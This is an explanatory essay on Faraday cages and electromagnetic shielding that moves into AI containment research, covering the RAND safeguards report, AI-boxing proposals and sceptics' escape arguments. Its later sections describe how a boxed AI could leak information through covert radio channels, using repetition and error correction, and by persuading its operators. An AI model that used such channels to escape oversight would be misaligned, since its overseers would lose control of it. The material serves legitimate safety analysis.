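# Faraday Cages and Electromagnetic Isolation for Containing Computers and AI Systems

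## How metal enclosures block electromagnetic fields

A Faraday cage is an enclosure of conducting material, either solid metal or mesh, that weakens electromagnetic fields crossing its walls. It is named after Michael Faraday, the English physicist who reported experiments with a twelve-foot mesh cube in 1836. Benjamin Franklin had noted in 1755 that no electric field exists inside a continuous metal shell (Chapman, Hewett and Trefethen, *Mathematics of the Faraday Cage*, 2015). A familiar example is the microwave oven, whose perforated metal door keeps microwaves in but lets out light, which has a far shorter wavelength. Laboratories use similar enclosures to shield sensitive instruments, and governments use them to shield rooms where staff handle secrets.

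Some researchers have proposed using a metal room to keep a computer, or an AI system running on it, from communicating with anything outside. The obvious measure is to disconnect the computer from all networks, which engineers call air-gapping. This stops ordinary network traffic, but the computer's electronics still emit radio energy. Whether the metal can block that energy depends on the frequency, how the walls are built, and whether the emission is accidental or deliberate.

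### Why computers leak

A changing electric current produces a changing magnetic field, which in turn produces a changing electric field, and the two travel outward together as a wave. Computers are full of changing currents because they represent data by switching voltages between two levels, billions of times a second in modern processors. The switching is so abrupt that the signal contains its basic frequency and a long series of multiples of it, called harmonics. Each circuit board track and attached cable acts to some degree as an antenna for some of these frequencies.

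The US military learned by accident that its encryption equipment leaked readable signals, according to *TEMPEST*, a partly declassified internal history by the US National Security Agency. In 1943 the military was using a Bell Telephone device, the 131-B2 mixer, to encrypt teletypewriter messages. A researcher testing one at Bell Labs noticed that an oscilloscope in a distant part of the laboratory showed a spike each time the machine stepped. Closer study showed that the text of the message could be read from the spikes. The Army's Signal Corps, which had bought the machines, doubted that anyone could exploit such faint pulses in the field and told Bell to prove it. Bell's engineers set up in a building on Varick Street in New York, about 80 feet from a Signal Corps cryptographic centre, and recorded its signals for roughly an hour. After another three or four hours, they had recovered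 some three quarters of the centre's messages in plain text.

Bell Labs then suggested three remedies: shielding to block radiation through space, filtering to stop signals from escaping along power and signal lines, and masking to obscure the signal with others. It built a shielded and filtered mixer, but had to encapsulate almost the whole machine to contain the signals. Heat built up, maintenance became extremely difficult, and operators could hardly reach the controls. The Signal Corps rejected the design and instead advised commanders to control a zone about 100 feet across. After the war, the files were lost and the problem was forgotten until 1951, when the CIA, experimenting with the same mixer, read plain text about a quarter of a mile down the signal line. Government engineers then examined all their other cipher machines and found that every one radiated. According to the NSA history,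 such emissions could in some cases travel half a mile or more through the air, and a mile or more along wires and water pipes. The agency's cover name for the problem was TEMPEST.

Civilians took notice in 1985, when van Eck's *Electromagnetic Radiation from Video Display Units* showed that inexpensive, widely available equipment could reproduce the contents of a computer screen from several hundred metres away, and for some models from more than a kilometre. Van Eck, an engineer at the research laboratories of the Dutch post and telephone company, estimated the maximum range at about 1 km for a terminal in a plastic case and about 200 m for one in a metal case. All of the terminals were within the radio interference limits then under discussion for office equipment, so meeting those limits did not prevent eavesdropping.

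Van Eck wrote that a complete metal shield would almost eliminate the radiation, but that nobody could build one around a working terminal, because the user has to see the screen and reach the keyboard, cables have to come in, and warm air has to get out. Bell's engineers had run into much the same problem forty years earlier. The same physics applies to newer screens, and according to IEEE's overview *Tempest / Data Security*, flat panels and high-speed data connections present similar risks at other frequencies. TEMPEST now refers to both the threat and the standards for suppressing it. Most of the emission limits in those standards remain classified.

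### Fields that stand still

The physics is simplest when the field does not change. Metal contains electrons that are free to move. When a closed metal box stands in an electric field, the field pushes electrons towards one side of the box and leaves a surplus of positive charge on the other. The displaced charges create a field of their own, which points the opposite way. As long as any field remains in the metal, electrons go on moving, so they come to rest only when the two fields cancel. With no charge in the cavity, the cancellation holds there too. Harvard's *Electrostatic Shielding*, a guide to a lecture demonstration, calls the opposing field the "back-field". The thickness of the wall makes no difference. (None of this helps against a steady magnetic field, which goes through copper almost as if the copper were absent.)

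A hollow conductor does not block the field of a charge inside it unless the conductor is grounded. The charge draws opposite charge to the inner surface and leaves an equal charge on the outer one, which produces a field outside. Connecting the shell to the ground removes this field by letting the outer charge drain away. Early editions of the textbook *The Feynman Lectures on Physics* got this wrong by leaving out the word "grounded". In *Excerpt from Kip's intro to the millennial ed*, the physicist Kip Thorne counts the omission among the few true errors of physics in the work and reports that a student, Beulah Elizabeth Cox, had relied on the faulty sentence in an exam.

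The exception is of little use for getting a signal out of the enclosure. The static electric field outside a closed shell depends only on the total charge of the shell and its contents, and without a wire through the wall, nothing inside can change that total. Moving charge around inside the shell leaves the static field outside the same, so a computer would need changing fields to send a signal.

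### Waves: reflection and absorption

Engineers measure a shield by its attenuation, or shielding effectiveness, which is how much weaker the field is with the shield than without it. They state it in decibels (dB), and every 20 dB divides the field strength by 10 and the power by 100. A 60 dB wall cuts the field to a thousandth and the power to a millionth, and a 100 dB wall cuts the power to one ten-billionth. Because the scale is logarithmic, the values for independent stages add, so two 40 dB stages give 80 dB.

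A metal sheet weakens an electromagnetic wave by reflection at its surface and by absorption. Every wave has an impedance, the ratio of its electric to its magnetic field, which is about 377 ohms in empty space but a small fraction of an ohm in copper at radio frequencies. This sudden change in impedance causes the field to reflect off the metal (Piper, 2015). LearnEMC's *Shielding Theory* adds that the reflection loss depends only on the mismatch between the two impedances, not on the sheet's thickness.

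The part of the wave that does enter the metal drives currents there. The currents turn its energy into heat, and the field dies away exponentially with depth. The depth at which it has fallen to 1/e of its surface value, about 37%, is the skin depth, δ. For a good conductor, in the form that Clemson University gives with its online shielding calculator,

δ = 1/√(πfμσ)

where f is the frequency, μ the magnetic permeability of the metal (how strongly it responds to a magnetic field) and σ its electrical conductivity. Each skin depth of metal multiplies the field by 1/e, which is a loss of 8.7 dB. A sheet of thickness t therefore absorbs about 8.7 × t/δ decibels. Since the frequency stands under a square root, a hundredfold rise in frequency makes the skin depth ten times smaller and the absorption, in decibels, ten times larger.

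For a sheet of copper one millimetre thick the formula gives the following.

| Frequency | Skin depth in copper | Absorption in 1 mm |
|---|---|---|
| 50 Hz (mains electricity) | 9.3 mm | about 1 dB |
| 10 kHz | 0.66 mm | about 13 dB |
| 1 MHz | 0.066 mm | about 130 dB |
| 1 GHz (near mobile phone bands) | 0.0021 mm | about 4,150 dB |

At 50 Hz the sheet is about a tenth of a skin depth thick and absorbs almost nothing. At 1 GHz it is nearly 500 skin depths thick, and in theory absorption would reduce the field by a factor of more than 10^200. No instrument could measure so large a reduction, and in a real room far more energy will get through by other routes than through the metal. Even foil is thick enough at radio frequencies. In a worked exercise, the University of Oviedo's *Electromagnetic Compatibility Testing* calculates an absorption loss of 92 dB for copper foil 0.05 mm thick at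 200 MHz. Reflection adds about 85 dB by the standard formula.

Low-frequency magnetic fields are the hardest to contain with metal. Copper absorbs little at the low end of the table, but absorption is only part of the total shielding. At 50 Hz, copper would reflect a wave from a distant source strongly enough to make up for the weak absorption. However, a 50 Hz wave is 6,000 km long, so any receiver near the building is well within one wavelength of the source. At that distance the field has not yet settled into a travelling wave, and close to a loop of current it is mostly magnetic. Reflection depends on the difference in impedance between the field and the metal. A mostly magnetic field has a low impedance, much closer to that of copper, so most of the reflection is lost.

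Steel shields better than copper against some fields. Its permeability is far higher, which makes its skin depth smaller, but it conducts less well and so reflects less. In Compliance Magazine's *EMC concepts explained* compares sheets of the two metals half a millimetre thick. Steel absorbs more at every frequency, but copper provides more total shielding up to about 4,200 Hz, above which steel provides more. The comparison assumes a plane wave striking the sheet head-on. Both metals reflect less of the field from a nearby magnetic source, so copper's advantage in reflection matters less and steel compares more favourably.

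All these formulas describe an unbroken metal sheet, which in theory shields better as the frequency rises. Piper notes that real shields typically shield less well at higher frequencies because they have openings.

### Cages made of wire

Many cages are made of mesh, which is lighter and cheaper than sheet metal and lets air and light through. For a long time, physicists assumed that mesh shields nearly as well as sheet. One source for this assumption is a short passage in The Feynman Lectures on Physics, which considers an infinite flat row of evenly spaced, parallel charged wires. The field is uniform far from the row but varies from wire to wire close to it. Feynman splits this variation into sine waves and shows that the slowest to fade falls to e^(−2π), or about 1/535, of its strength with each wire spacing of distance from the row. He concludes that the fields inside a closed screen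 are zero beyond a few wire spacings from the screen.

Chapman and colleagues, three mathematicians at Oxford, looked for a proper derivation of this for an actual cage, failed to find one and made their own. The answer was different. Their model is a cross-section through a cage of long parallel wires. There are n wires of radius r, spaced evenly round a circle of radius 1 and connected so that they all sit at the same voltage. A charge outside the circle supplies the field. In the space between the wires the electric potential φ obeys Laplace's equation, ∇²φ = 0, and the field strength is the steepness of φ. The quantity of interest is the field that remains at the centre of the cage. For many thin wires it comes to

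field at centre ≈ 2|log r| / (n × d)

where d is the distance from the centre to the charge outside. They backed the numerical result with a proof that, for any outside source of bounded strength, the field at the centre cannot exceed a bound that also scales as |log r|/n.

So the field falls only in proportion to the number of wires. The next table gives some of their computed values for a charge at distance 2, with the equivalent attenuation in decibels. With no cage, the field would be 0.5.

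| Number of wires | Field, r = 0.001 | Attenuation | Field, r = 0.000001 | Attenuation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.1406 | 11 dB | 0.2598 | 6 dB |
| 40 | 0.0693 | 17 dB | 0.1681 | 9 dB |
| 80 | 0.0297 | 25 dB | 0.0954 | 14 dB |
| 160 | 0.0112 | 33 dB | 0.0492 | 20 dB |
| 320 | 0.0036 | 43 dB | 0.0239 | 26 dB |

Doubling the number of wires roughly halves the field, a reduction of about 6 dB (somewhat more once the wires are close together). Making the wires a thousand times thinner weakens the shielding by only 5 to 17 dB, because the field depends only logarithmically on their radius. As a physical example for the left-hand columns, a cage two metres across, with 320 wires each two millimetres thick and about two centimetres apart, reduces a static field by 43 dB. If shielding were exponential, as Feynman's argument suggests, the field at the centre of such a cage would be negligible.

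A wire cage shields less well than a solid shell because it is hard to push charge onto a thin wire. In a solid shell, charge spreads out until it exactly cancels the outside field. On thin wires, the charge is crowded together and repels itself, so each additional bit takes more energy to add, and the charge that builds up cancels only part of the field. Chapman and colleagues describe the cage as a surface of limited capacitance. When they smooth the separate wires into a continuous wall, its shielding depends on one number, α = n / log(1/(nr)), and the field at the centre becomes 2/((α + 2)d). A perfect shell has infinite α. Twelve wires of radius 0.01 have an α of about 5.7, which leaves a field of 0.13 at the centre, roughly a quarter of the unshielded field.

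They also calculated the field that would remain if one could set the charges on the circle to the amounts a perfect shell would carry at those points. With 40 such charges, the field at the centre drops to about 2 × 10⁻¹², and it shrinks exponentially as the number of charges grows. A real cage of 40 wires of radius 0.01 leaves a field of 0.023, about ten billion times as much, because the charges on its wires do not settle into those amounts on their own.

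Chapman and colleagues object that Feynman's lecture gives the wires equal charges, whereas those in a real cage have equal voltages, that its wires have no thickness, and that it includes no outside field to screen. They add that James Clerk Maxwell treated the same flat row of wires correctly in 1873, including their thickness. *Is Feynman's Analysis of Electrostatic Screening Correct?* (Subbarao and Mahajan, 2016) defends Feynman, showing that his solution for infinitely thin wires can be used to build solutions for wires of any thickness and cross-section, and that the exponential decay away from an endless row still holds. But it agrees that a closed ring is a different problem and that its shielding is not exponential. It also cites an earlier calculation by Paul Martin in which the field inside a ring of n wires falls as (2 log n)/n even when the wires are infinitely thin, which seems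 to contradict the Oxford finding that such wires do not screen at all. The two results disagree about the effect of thickness, but neither formula is exponential in n.

Jakoby, Beigelbeck and Voglhuber-Brunnmaier have since shown how the two results fit together. The field inside a wire cage is the sum of a ripple with the same period as the wires and a smooth part that varies slowly across the whole cage. The ripple dominates just behind the wires and, in a large cage with closely spaced wires, dies away exponentially, as Feynman said. The smooth part reaches all the way to the centre, because the charges on the wires do not quite cancel the outside field. Feynman analysed the ripple correctly but wrongly concluded that nothing else would be left in a closed cage.

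Engineers seem to have known in practice that mesh has limits. Ali Niknejad, an electrical engineer at Berkeley who works on high-frequency circuits, told Physics World's *Are Faraday cages less effective than previously thought?* that the field has used solid metal to shield chips for some time. Chapman and colleagues suggest a kitchen experiment in which someone calls a mobile phone shut inside a microwave oven, and the phone will probably ring.

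### Resonance

The Oxford calculation deals with static fields. For waves, a metal enclosure also acts as a cavity, with natural frequencies at which waves bouncing between the walls reinforce one another. Hewett and Hewitt (2016), in *Homogenized boundary conditions and resonance effects in Faraday cages*, extended the model to waves about as long as the cage is wide and much longer than the gaps between the wires. At most frequencies these waves are weak inside the cage, and for long waves the cage performs much as it does in the static case. Close to the natural frequencies of the equivalent solid shell, however, the field inside can be stronger than it would be with no cage.

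The lowest resonant frequency of a round cage has a wavelength of about 2.6 times the cage's radius. For a radius of one metre, that is roughly 115 MHz, just above the FM radio band. Larger enclosures resonate at lower frequencies, and every enclosure has a series of resonances above its lowest one. Adding more wires does not eliminate resonance, because a finer mesh narrows the resonant band but raises the peak within it.

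The same analysis covers a source inside the cage, which is the case that matters for containment. Hewett and Hewitt find that, away from resonance, the field outside shrinks in proportion to the wire spacing. At resonance, however, the peak field outside grows as the spacing shrinks. This result comes from a two-dimensional model with perfectly conducting wires and a source whose strength stays fixed whatever the load on it. In a real room, the walls and equipment absorb energy, which lowers the peaks, and no transmitter has unlimited power. Even so, a cage's attenuation varies with frequency and dips at some frequencies, so measurements at only a handful of them may miss the worst dip.

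Shielding also depends on how the wires line up with the wave's polarisation, the direction in which its electric field points. Parallel wires can shield reasonably well against waves whose electric field runs along them, but they let through waves whose field runs across them. Hewett and Hewitt remark that this is why the mesh in an oven door is a criss-cross or a perforated sheet. The shape of the conductors also has a large effect. In Hewett and Hewitt's model, round wires with 54% of the perimeter left open shield as well as flat strips with only 22% left open.

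### From stopping spies to containing a sender

A shield for changing fields works in both directions. If the transmitter and receiver swap places, the same wall weakens the signal by the same number of decibels at the same frequency, a property physicists call reciprocity. A room that keeps a computer's emissions from a listener in the street will therefore also keep a radio signal in the street from reaching the computer. Containing an AI system means preventing it from sending information, or acting, outside a set boundary. Blocking incoming signals is also useful for this, since they could carry instructions or data to the system.

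The metal may be the same, but the opponent is not. In the TEMPEST problem the machine leaks by accident. It makes no effort to be heard: it emits whatever its circuits happen to emit, at whatever strength, and often only once. All the skill is on the listener's side. The defender can measure the emissions and suppress them until nothing readable arrives at the edge of the controlled zone. Distance helps, and so does noise, at least sometimes. One early US rule let a station without a 200-foot zone run ten teletypewriters at once, in the hope that their signals would blur together. (van Eck later found that a roomful of computer terminals gave no real protection of this kind, because even terminals of the same model radiated most strongly at different frequencies.)

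A capable AI system could deliberately try to send a message out without an ordinary transmitter. Software controls a computer's activity, which affects what the computer radiates, so software can in principle encode a message in the radiation. Security engineers call this a covert channel, which is a path that carries information but was not intended for communication. The system could favour the frequencies that the enclosure blocks least well, repeat the message, and add redundant symbols that let a receiver detect and correct errors.

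A sender can compensate for a shield by repeating its signal, but this slows transmission. When a receiver adds up N copies of a signal, the copies reinforce one another while the random noise partly cancels, which improves the ratio of signal power to noise power by a factor of N. A hundred repetitions therefore improve the ratio by 20 dB, and a million improve it by 60 dB. If a receiver could read at most a million bits per second from an unshielded machine, a 100 dB wall would cut the signal power by a factor of ten billion, and the sender would need ten billion times as long for each bit, or 10,000 seconds (a little under three hours). At that rate, sending a 256-bit encryption key would take about a month, and sending a terabyte of model weights (the learned numbers that make up an AI model) would take about 2.5 billion years.

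The example favors the sender because it assumes that someone has already placed a receiver that is set up to detect the signal and can stay synchronized with it for weeks. Still, it shows that attenuation slows a patient sender more than it stops one, so a wall that keeps a large file from leaking can still let a short secret through.

Deliberate transmission also undermines the usual way of certifying equipment. An emissions test records what a machine radiates during its normal work, but a machine that is deliberately sending a signal may be operating differently. For containment, the engineer has to assume the strongest signal the hardware could produce under any software, at the frequency the enclosure blocks least, for as long as the machine is switched on.

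## The case that physical limits can contain a capable AI

A sender that chooses its signal and repeats it for weeks is harder to contain than a machine that leaks by accident. Some researchers still think that well-chosen barriers could hold even an artificial superintelligence, meaning an AI that far surpasses people at almost every mental task. They reason that intelligence only helps a system choose the best of the options that physics allows. A more intelligent program can, for example, find a better code for a faint radio signal, but it cannot make a copper wall less conductive.

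Vermeer and Heitzenrater make the fullest recent version of this argument in *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable Against an Artificial Superintelligent Agent?* (2025), a report for the American policy research organisation RAND. They also summarised the report in an essay of the same name. They object to discussions that treat a superintelligence as almost omnipotent, and propose treating it as an extremely capable attacker that still has limits.

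### Three kinds of limit

Vermeer and Heitzenrater draw on limits from computational complexity, information theory and the manipulation of the physical world.

Computational complexity concerns how much work a problem takes. A 256-bit encryption key has about 10^77 possible values. Suppose a conventional computer could test each one using only the minimum energy that thermodynamics requires to erase a single bit, about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature. Trying them all would still take the Sun's entire output for more than 10^22 years. But this only rules out brute force. A mathematical shortcut would avoid the search, and nobody has proved that the ciphers in common use have none.

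Information theory sets firmer limits. Claude Shannon showed in the 1940s that a noisy channel has a maximum rate at which it can carry information reliably:

C = B log₂(1 + S/N)

where C is the capacity in bits per second, B the bandwidth, S the signal power at the receiver and N the noise power. A better code can bring the sender closer to this rate but never past it. When the signal is much weaker than the noise, the capacity is proportional to the signal power, so no code can undo the slowdown that a shield causes.

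This makes it possible to set an upper limit on how much data gets through a shield, however clever the sender. Against room-temperature noise at radio frequencies, a receiver needs at least about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit. If a computer radiates a billionth of a watt inside a 100 dB enclosure, even a receiver that collected everything that escaped could get at most about 36 bits per second. At that rate, a terabyte of model weights would take some 7,000 years to leak, but a 256-bit key would take seven seconds. The limit rises with the power that software can make the hardware radiate, so a defender has to know that power as well as the attenuation of the wall.

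Physics also limits what anyone can predict. AI Impacts' *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* points out that in chaotic systems tiny uncertainties grow until they dominate the outcome. Quantum mechanics guarantees some uncertainty at the atomic scale, and no amount of intelligence can remove it. A defender can therefore use physical randomness to make keys that an attacker cannot guess.

### Building safeguards from limits

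A limit does not protect anything until someone builds a system around it. Vermeer and Heitzenrater borrow four terms from security engineering to describe such a system. Primitives are building blocks based on physics or mathematics. Protocols define how the primitives interact. Practices add the real-world constraints that keep a protocol usable, and a threat model is an exact description of what the attacker can do.

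For a shielded room, the primitive would be the metal's attenuation. The protocol might require that the computer run only inside the room, with the door shut and no network connection. Practices would include testing the room and keeping its door seals clean. The threat model would have to state how strong a signal the computer can produce, how close a receiver can get and how long it can listen, because a claim that the room is secure has no definite meaning without these numbers.

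Safeguards can also be layered. An attacker who has to get past several of them spends more time, computing power or energy, and has more chances to make a noticeable mistake. If each of five independent layers had a 30% chance of exposing an attack, an attacker would get through all five unnoticed about 17% of the time. That calculation no longer holds if one stolen password or badly fitted door defeats several layers at once, as may happen.

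Vermeer and Heitzenrater want the layers to give defenders time to notice an attack and respond, since they do not expect every layer to hold indefinitely. They apply the same reasoning to people. An AI might persuade someone to let it past the controls, so they require several people to authorise a sensitive step.

### Alice, Bob and AIvan

Vermeer and Heitzenrater illustrate this with two people, Alice and Bob, who want to exchange a message that an AI adversary called AIvan is trying to intercept. AIvan's abilities grow in stages, from finding stored keys to inventing new physics, and the defenders add a control at each stage.

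The defenders first move their key material offline, so that AIvan cannot find it by breaking into a networked computer. They then add Faraday shielding. This order indicates that the shielding is meant to block the signals the offline machine gives off, which are a remote attacker's remaining technical route to the keys. This is the TEMPEST problem, with a superintelligence as the attacker instead of a foreign intelligence service.

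Shielding the machine does not protect the encrypted message, which AIvan can still intercept on its way from Alice to Bob. The defenders therefore adopt post-quantum algorithms, which rely on problems that even powerful quantum computers are thought unable to solve in a practical time. According to AI Frontiers' *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It*, research on post-quantum public-key encryption has clustered around a few mathematical constructs. A single mathematical discovery could thus undermine several algorithms.

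The last control is a one-time pad, whose security does not depend on any computational problem being hard. Alice and Bob share a random key k that is as long as the message m, and Alice sends c = m ⊕ k, where ⊕ means adding the two bit by bit and discarding the carry. For any message of that length, exactly one key would have produced the c that AIvan sees. Since all keys are equally likely, AIvan learns nothing from c about which of these messages Alice sent, however much computing power it has. The key must be truly random, and Alice and Bob must keep it secret and never reuse it. They therefore still need the offline storage and the shielding to protect the key physically.

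Otto, in *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try*, a commentary on the report, quotes its conclusion that AIvan keeps some chance of success but that the defenders can reliably make it vanishingly small. (Otto is unsure of this, partly because human attackers have already got past many of the safeguards involved.)

### When the AI is inside the cage

The scenario supports using Faraday cages for containment only indirectly, because AIvan is outside the shield, trying to get at a human secret. Otto distinguishes between containing a superintelligence at its source and stopping it when it tries to do harm, and places the RAND report in the second group because the report's aim is to protect American infrastructure from attack.

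Unlike Alice's offline computer, which leaks only by accident, an enclosed AI might signal on purpose. A containment team also has more to protect than Alice, who has to hide a key and a message. The team may have to stop any unauthorised information from leaving, including a few bits that tell an accomplice to act.

Encryption also cannot serve its original purpose, because the AI already knows whatever it wants to send. *Planning to build a cryptographic box with perfect secrecy* would instead use the one-time pad to enclose a superintelligence so that no readable output gets out. Its author acknowledges that one-time pads failed in an unexpected way during the Second World War. A reader asked how anyone would know whether such a system had worked if it released no output.

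In other respects, enclosing the AI helps the defenders. They choose the hardware, the power supply and the hours of operation, and can switch the machine off, whereas Alice and Bob control nothing about AIvan. AIvan can also place the best receiver it can get next to Alice's building, while an enclosed AI has to rely on whatever receivers happen to be outside, unless it has a human accomplice or another AI there. The physical limits apply in both cases, but the RAND scenario does not show how well a defender could enforce them against a sender inside the room.

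### Earlier plans for a box

Researchers had proposed confining AI systems well before the RAND report. In *Leakproofing the Singularity* (2012), Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, defined the task as keeping an AI in an environment from which it cannot exchange unauthorised information through either legitimate or covert channels. This is a demanding standard for a physical barrier, which has to stop every unintended signal as well as network traffic. *AI Boxing (Containment)*, by Bloom and Multicore, lists strategies discussed in Yampolskiy's paper and another from 2012, including physically isolating the AI with no control over any machinery, limiting its inputs and outputs, and periodically resetting its memory.

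Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy (2016), in *The AGI Containment Problem*, had the narrower aim of containing artificial general intelligence (AGI) while developers tested it before use. AGI means AI with roughly human ability across most mental tasks. The tests had to be safe even when the developers did not know the system's goals or abilities. Some goals would give it reasons to tamper with the tests, copy itself onto the internet or persuade its developers to do something dangerous. The container therefore has to cut the system off from the internet and protect the tests from interference, but only during testing.

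A year later, the same three researchers followed this up with *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* (2017), which focuses on sandboxing software, meaning programs that restrict what another program can reach. The paper lists air gapping among its keywords but relies mostly on software. In such a design, a metal wall would be a backup in case the software failed.

Turchin (2021) combined the known ideas about boxing into a single model based on the safety engineering of nuclear power plants, which rely on several levels of defence. The model's levels begin with a fail-safe design for the AI and limits on its capabilities. In such a scheme, a physical barrier does not need to be perfect, because other levels also help prevent an accident.

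### A sealed room with a person inside

*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) describes the most detailed physical design, a room with a Faraday cage. The safety of the AI in this design depends on the room.

In reinforcement learning, a system learns to choose actions that earn it a numerical reward. A capable enough system might find that it could earn more by seizing control of the reward than by doing its task. To prevent this, Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence), which works in separate episodes and tries to maximise only the reward for the current one. Its computer is in a sealed room with a human operator, who reads its text on a screen and enters replies and rewards. Opening the door ends the episode, and any remaining steps earn zero reward.

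The agent could still persuade the operator to do something for it outside. But the rewards for that episode would be final by the time the operator left the room, so the agent would have nothing to gain. The walls therefore only have to keep information in until the episode ends, after which the operator can walk out remembering what the agent wrote.

The agent has to learn how its rewards work, and it might learn something false. It could come to believe that its reward is whatever number the computer's memory ends up holding, and then get the operator to arrange for someone to change that number later. To address this, Cohen and colleagues give less initial weight to models of the world that need more memory to simulate events during an episode. Each model's initial weight is proportional to β^ℓ, where ℓ is the memory it needs and β is a number between 0 and 1. They call a model benign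 if the rewards it predicts do not depend on outside events that the agent's actions caused in the same episode. They prove that the probability that the agent will eventually use only benign models approaches 1 as β approaches 0.

The proof assumes that nobody has tampered with the computer, that the true environment is among the models the agent considers, and that any accurate model that is not benign needs more memory than the true one. The sealed room makes the memory assumption plausible. If the agent's actions cannot change the outside world in a way that affects the room before the door opens, an accurate model can save memory by treating the outside world as frozen during the episode. If a signal could get out and lead to a change in the reward before the door opened, an accurate model would have to track the outside world, and the argument would fail. A leak that only let signals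 out would breach the seal, but would not by itself give this agent a reason to use it.

In the room that Cohen and colleagues propose, the operator sits in a glass box. The box is surrounded by a near-vacuum, then a concrete box, a second near-vacuum, and a second concrete box with a Faraday cage around it. The computer is built into the inner wall of the inner concrete box, where the operator can see the screen but not reach the hardware, and the operator enters text by blocking laser beams. If the pressure rises in either vacuum, the system erases the computer's memory and blows up the whole structure with the operator inside. They judge the cost well within the budget of a nation or a large company.

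They assume that information can cross space only as matter waves such as sound, as packets of matter, as light or as gravitational waves. They also assume that the operator cannot use only body and clothes to start a nuclear reaction or control the emission of particles that pass through glass. They argue that builders could therefore limit the information the operator sends out during an episode to below a chosen number of bits. The hardest part is blocking sound that travels through the solid support holding up the glass box. They propose damping it and masking the rest with noise, but leave the engineering unsolved. They also consider whether someone could detect the operator's movements from the neutrinos a human body blocks, about one every few years.

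By contrast, they cover radio waves in one sentence, stating that the cage blocks the relevant frequencies, and give no attenuation figure. Their analysis is mostly about what a person without equipment could send. But a computer is a much stronger source of radio energy, and in their design the computer sits outside the glass box and the first vacuum. A vacuum does not stop radio waves, so apart from whatever the concrete absorbs, the cage alone has to contain the computer's emissions.

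### What its supporters concede

None of these researchers claims to have a perfect container. Cohen and colleagues call their algorithm "wildly intractable", meaning that no real computer could run it. Their proof covers only the agent's eventual behaviour, and they offer informal arguments for the period before that. Turchin describes confinement as a low-quality solution that may still stop some treacherous AIs when developers add it to other measures. Yampolskiy hoped his confinement protocol might delay the harm from a superintelligence.

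Vermeer and Heitzenrater present their view as a hypothesis that still needs formal work and testing, and accept that perfect containment may never exist. The report also calls for repeated and thorough re-evaluation of any judgement that a system is secure. Otto notes that this could take years. RAND's *Planning and Preparedness*, a page about the research programme, still includes the question of what practical safeguards, "if any", could constrain a superintelligent system.

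## The case that a shielded AI would still get out

Even sceptics of containment accept that a defender can cut an AI off completely. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, make this point in *Can developers just keep the AI in a box?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They write that developers could bury the computers in a dozen metres of concrete and let nobody near them. The AI would then be "safe, but useless", because it could not cure a disease or invent anything for anyone.

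Yudkowsky and Soares object that a shielded AI could still affect the world through anyone who uses it. Suppose it may talk to only one person, and she builds the technology it describes without fully understanding it. The AI is then acting through her, whether or not it has tricked her. They add that AI companies are not trying to isolate their systems, because a system that can read email and browse the web earns more money. *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016) uses a Faraday cage to illustrate the same trade-off, in which complete isolation might mean giving up the AI's benefits.

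This objection would hold even if the shield worked perfectly, because it concerns the output that people let through on purpose. It is strongest for output that nobody can check, such as the design of an unfamiliar machine, and weaker for a mathematical proof, which a small, well-understood program can verify. The shield is still useful, because there would be little point in inspecting what the AI prints on the screen if it could also send messages by radio.

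Sceptics also doubt that the barrier itself would hold, for three separate reasons: designers may overlook a physical channel, people have already beaten many of the proposed defences, and a single failure might be permanent.

### Channels nobody listed

Nick Bostrom discusses physical containment in *Superintelligence* (2014), in a chapter that John Danaher summarised for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies. An AI with no transmitter could still produce radio waves by moving electrons around inside its processors, though a Faraday cage might stop them. Bostrom regards physical containment as simple, but thinks it may have subtle weaknesses and may give its builders a false sense of security. Danaher asks how many readers had thought of the radio problem before he mentioned it. People who can miss that channel can also miss others, and an AI that understands physics better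 than they do might find them.

IAI's *The AI containment problem* makes this almost true by definition, because it describes covert channels as ones that the designers of a confinement system did not anticipate. The Alignment Forum entry *rich domain* is more exact. It calls a domain rich, relative to human intelligence, if it has too many possible strategies for people to search and its known mechanics do not let them easily prove that some outcome is impossible. Noughts and crosses on paper is not rich, but a real game between two people in a room is, because one could bribe the other or knock over the table.

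*Almost all real-world domains are rich*, on the explanatory website Arbital, which Yudkowsky helped to found, extends this to nearly every real situation. Its list of ways to win a real game of chess includes forcing badly designed circuits to act as a radio and breaking into a nearby wireless network. It makes an exception for a machine that can only report whether mathematical statements have proofs.

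The Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2025) makes the same point by analogy with a chimpanzee, which might feel safe from humans at the top of a tree because it could never predict ladders, chainsaws or helicopters. Similarly, someone who says an AI's escape is physically impossible may simply not have thought of the method it would use.

The chimpanzee in the analogy has no grounds for confidence because it has no theory of what can reach the top of a tree, whereas engineers have a theory of what can cross a copper wall. Ladders and helicopters obey the same laws of physics as everything else. The sceptic must therefore argue either that the engineers have applied the theory badly, by leaving out some component or route, or that the theory is wrong. Engineers often make the first kind of mistake, and the best-known example comes from a laboratory in England.

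### The evolved radio

Computer scientists sometimes design things by artificial evolution. A program generates many candidates at random, scores each one, keeps the best, and mixes and alters them to make the next generation. *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) describes an experiment in which the candidates were electronic circuits, and the program scored each one by building it in hardware and measuring what it did.

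The hardware was Layzell's "evolvable motherboard", a triangular grid of electronic switches into which he could plug components. By opening and closing switches, a PC could wire the components together in any combination. This experiment used ten transistors. The task was to produce a 25 kHz oscillator, a circuit whose output rises and falls at a steady rate. Engineers normally set the rate with a capacitor, which takes a known time to discharge. Layzell supplied none, to see whether evolution could find another way of keeping time.

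Ten transistors wired at random almost never oscillate, so at first there was nothing for the program to select. Layzell therefore also rewarded any strong output, even noise, to get the process started. For frequencies above 60 Hz, the score was

score = a + k × (f_min / f_max) × (f_target − |f_target − f|)

where a is the strength of the output, f its average frequency over 20 samples, f_min and f_max the lowest and highest of those samples, and k a constant. The ratio rewards a steady frequency, and the last bracket rewards one close to the target. At 60 Hz or below a circuit scored only a, so that it could not earn the frequency reward by picking up the 50 Hz hum of the mains.

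Half of the 20 runs produced circuits that oscillated within 1% of the target frequency. Bird and Layzell could not work out exactly how the circuits oscillated. Swapping the transistors for nominally identical ones changed the frequency by as much as 30%. A simulated circuit that included the stray capacitance they expected in the wiring did not oscillate.

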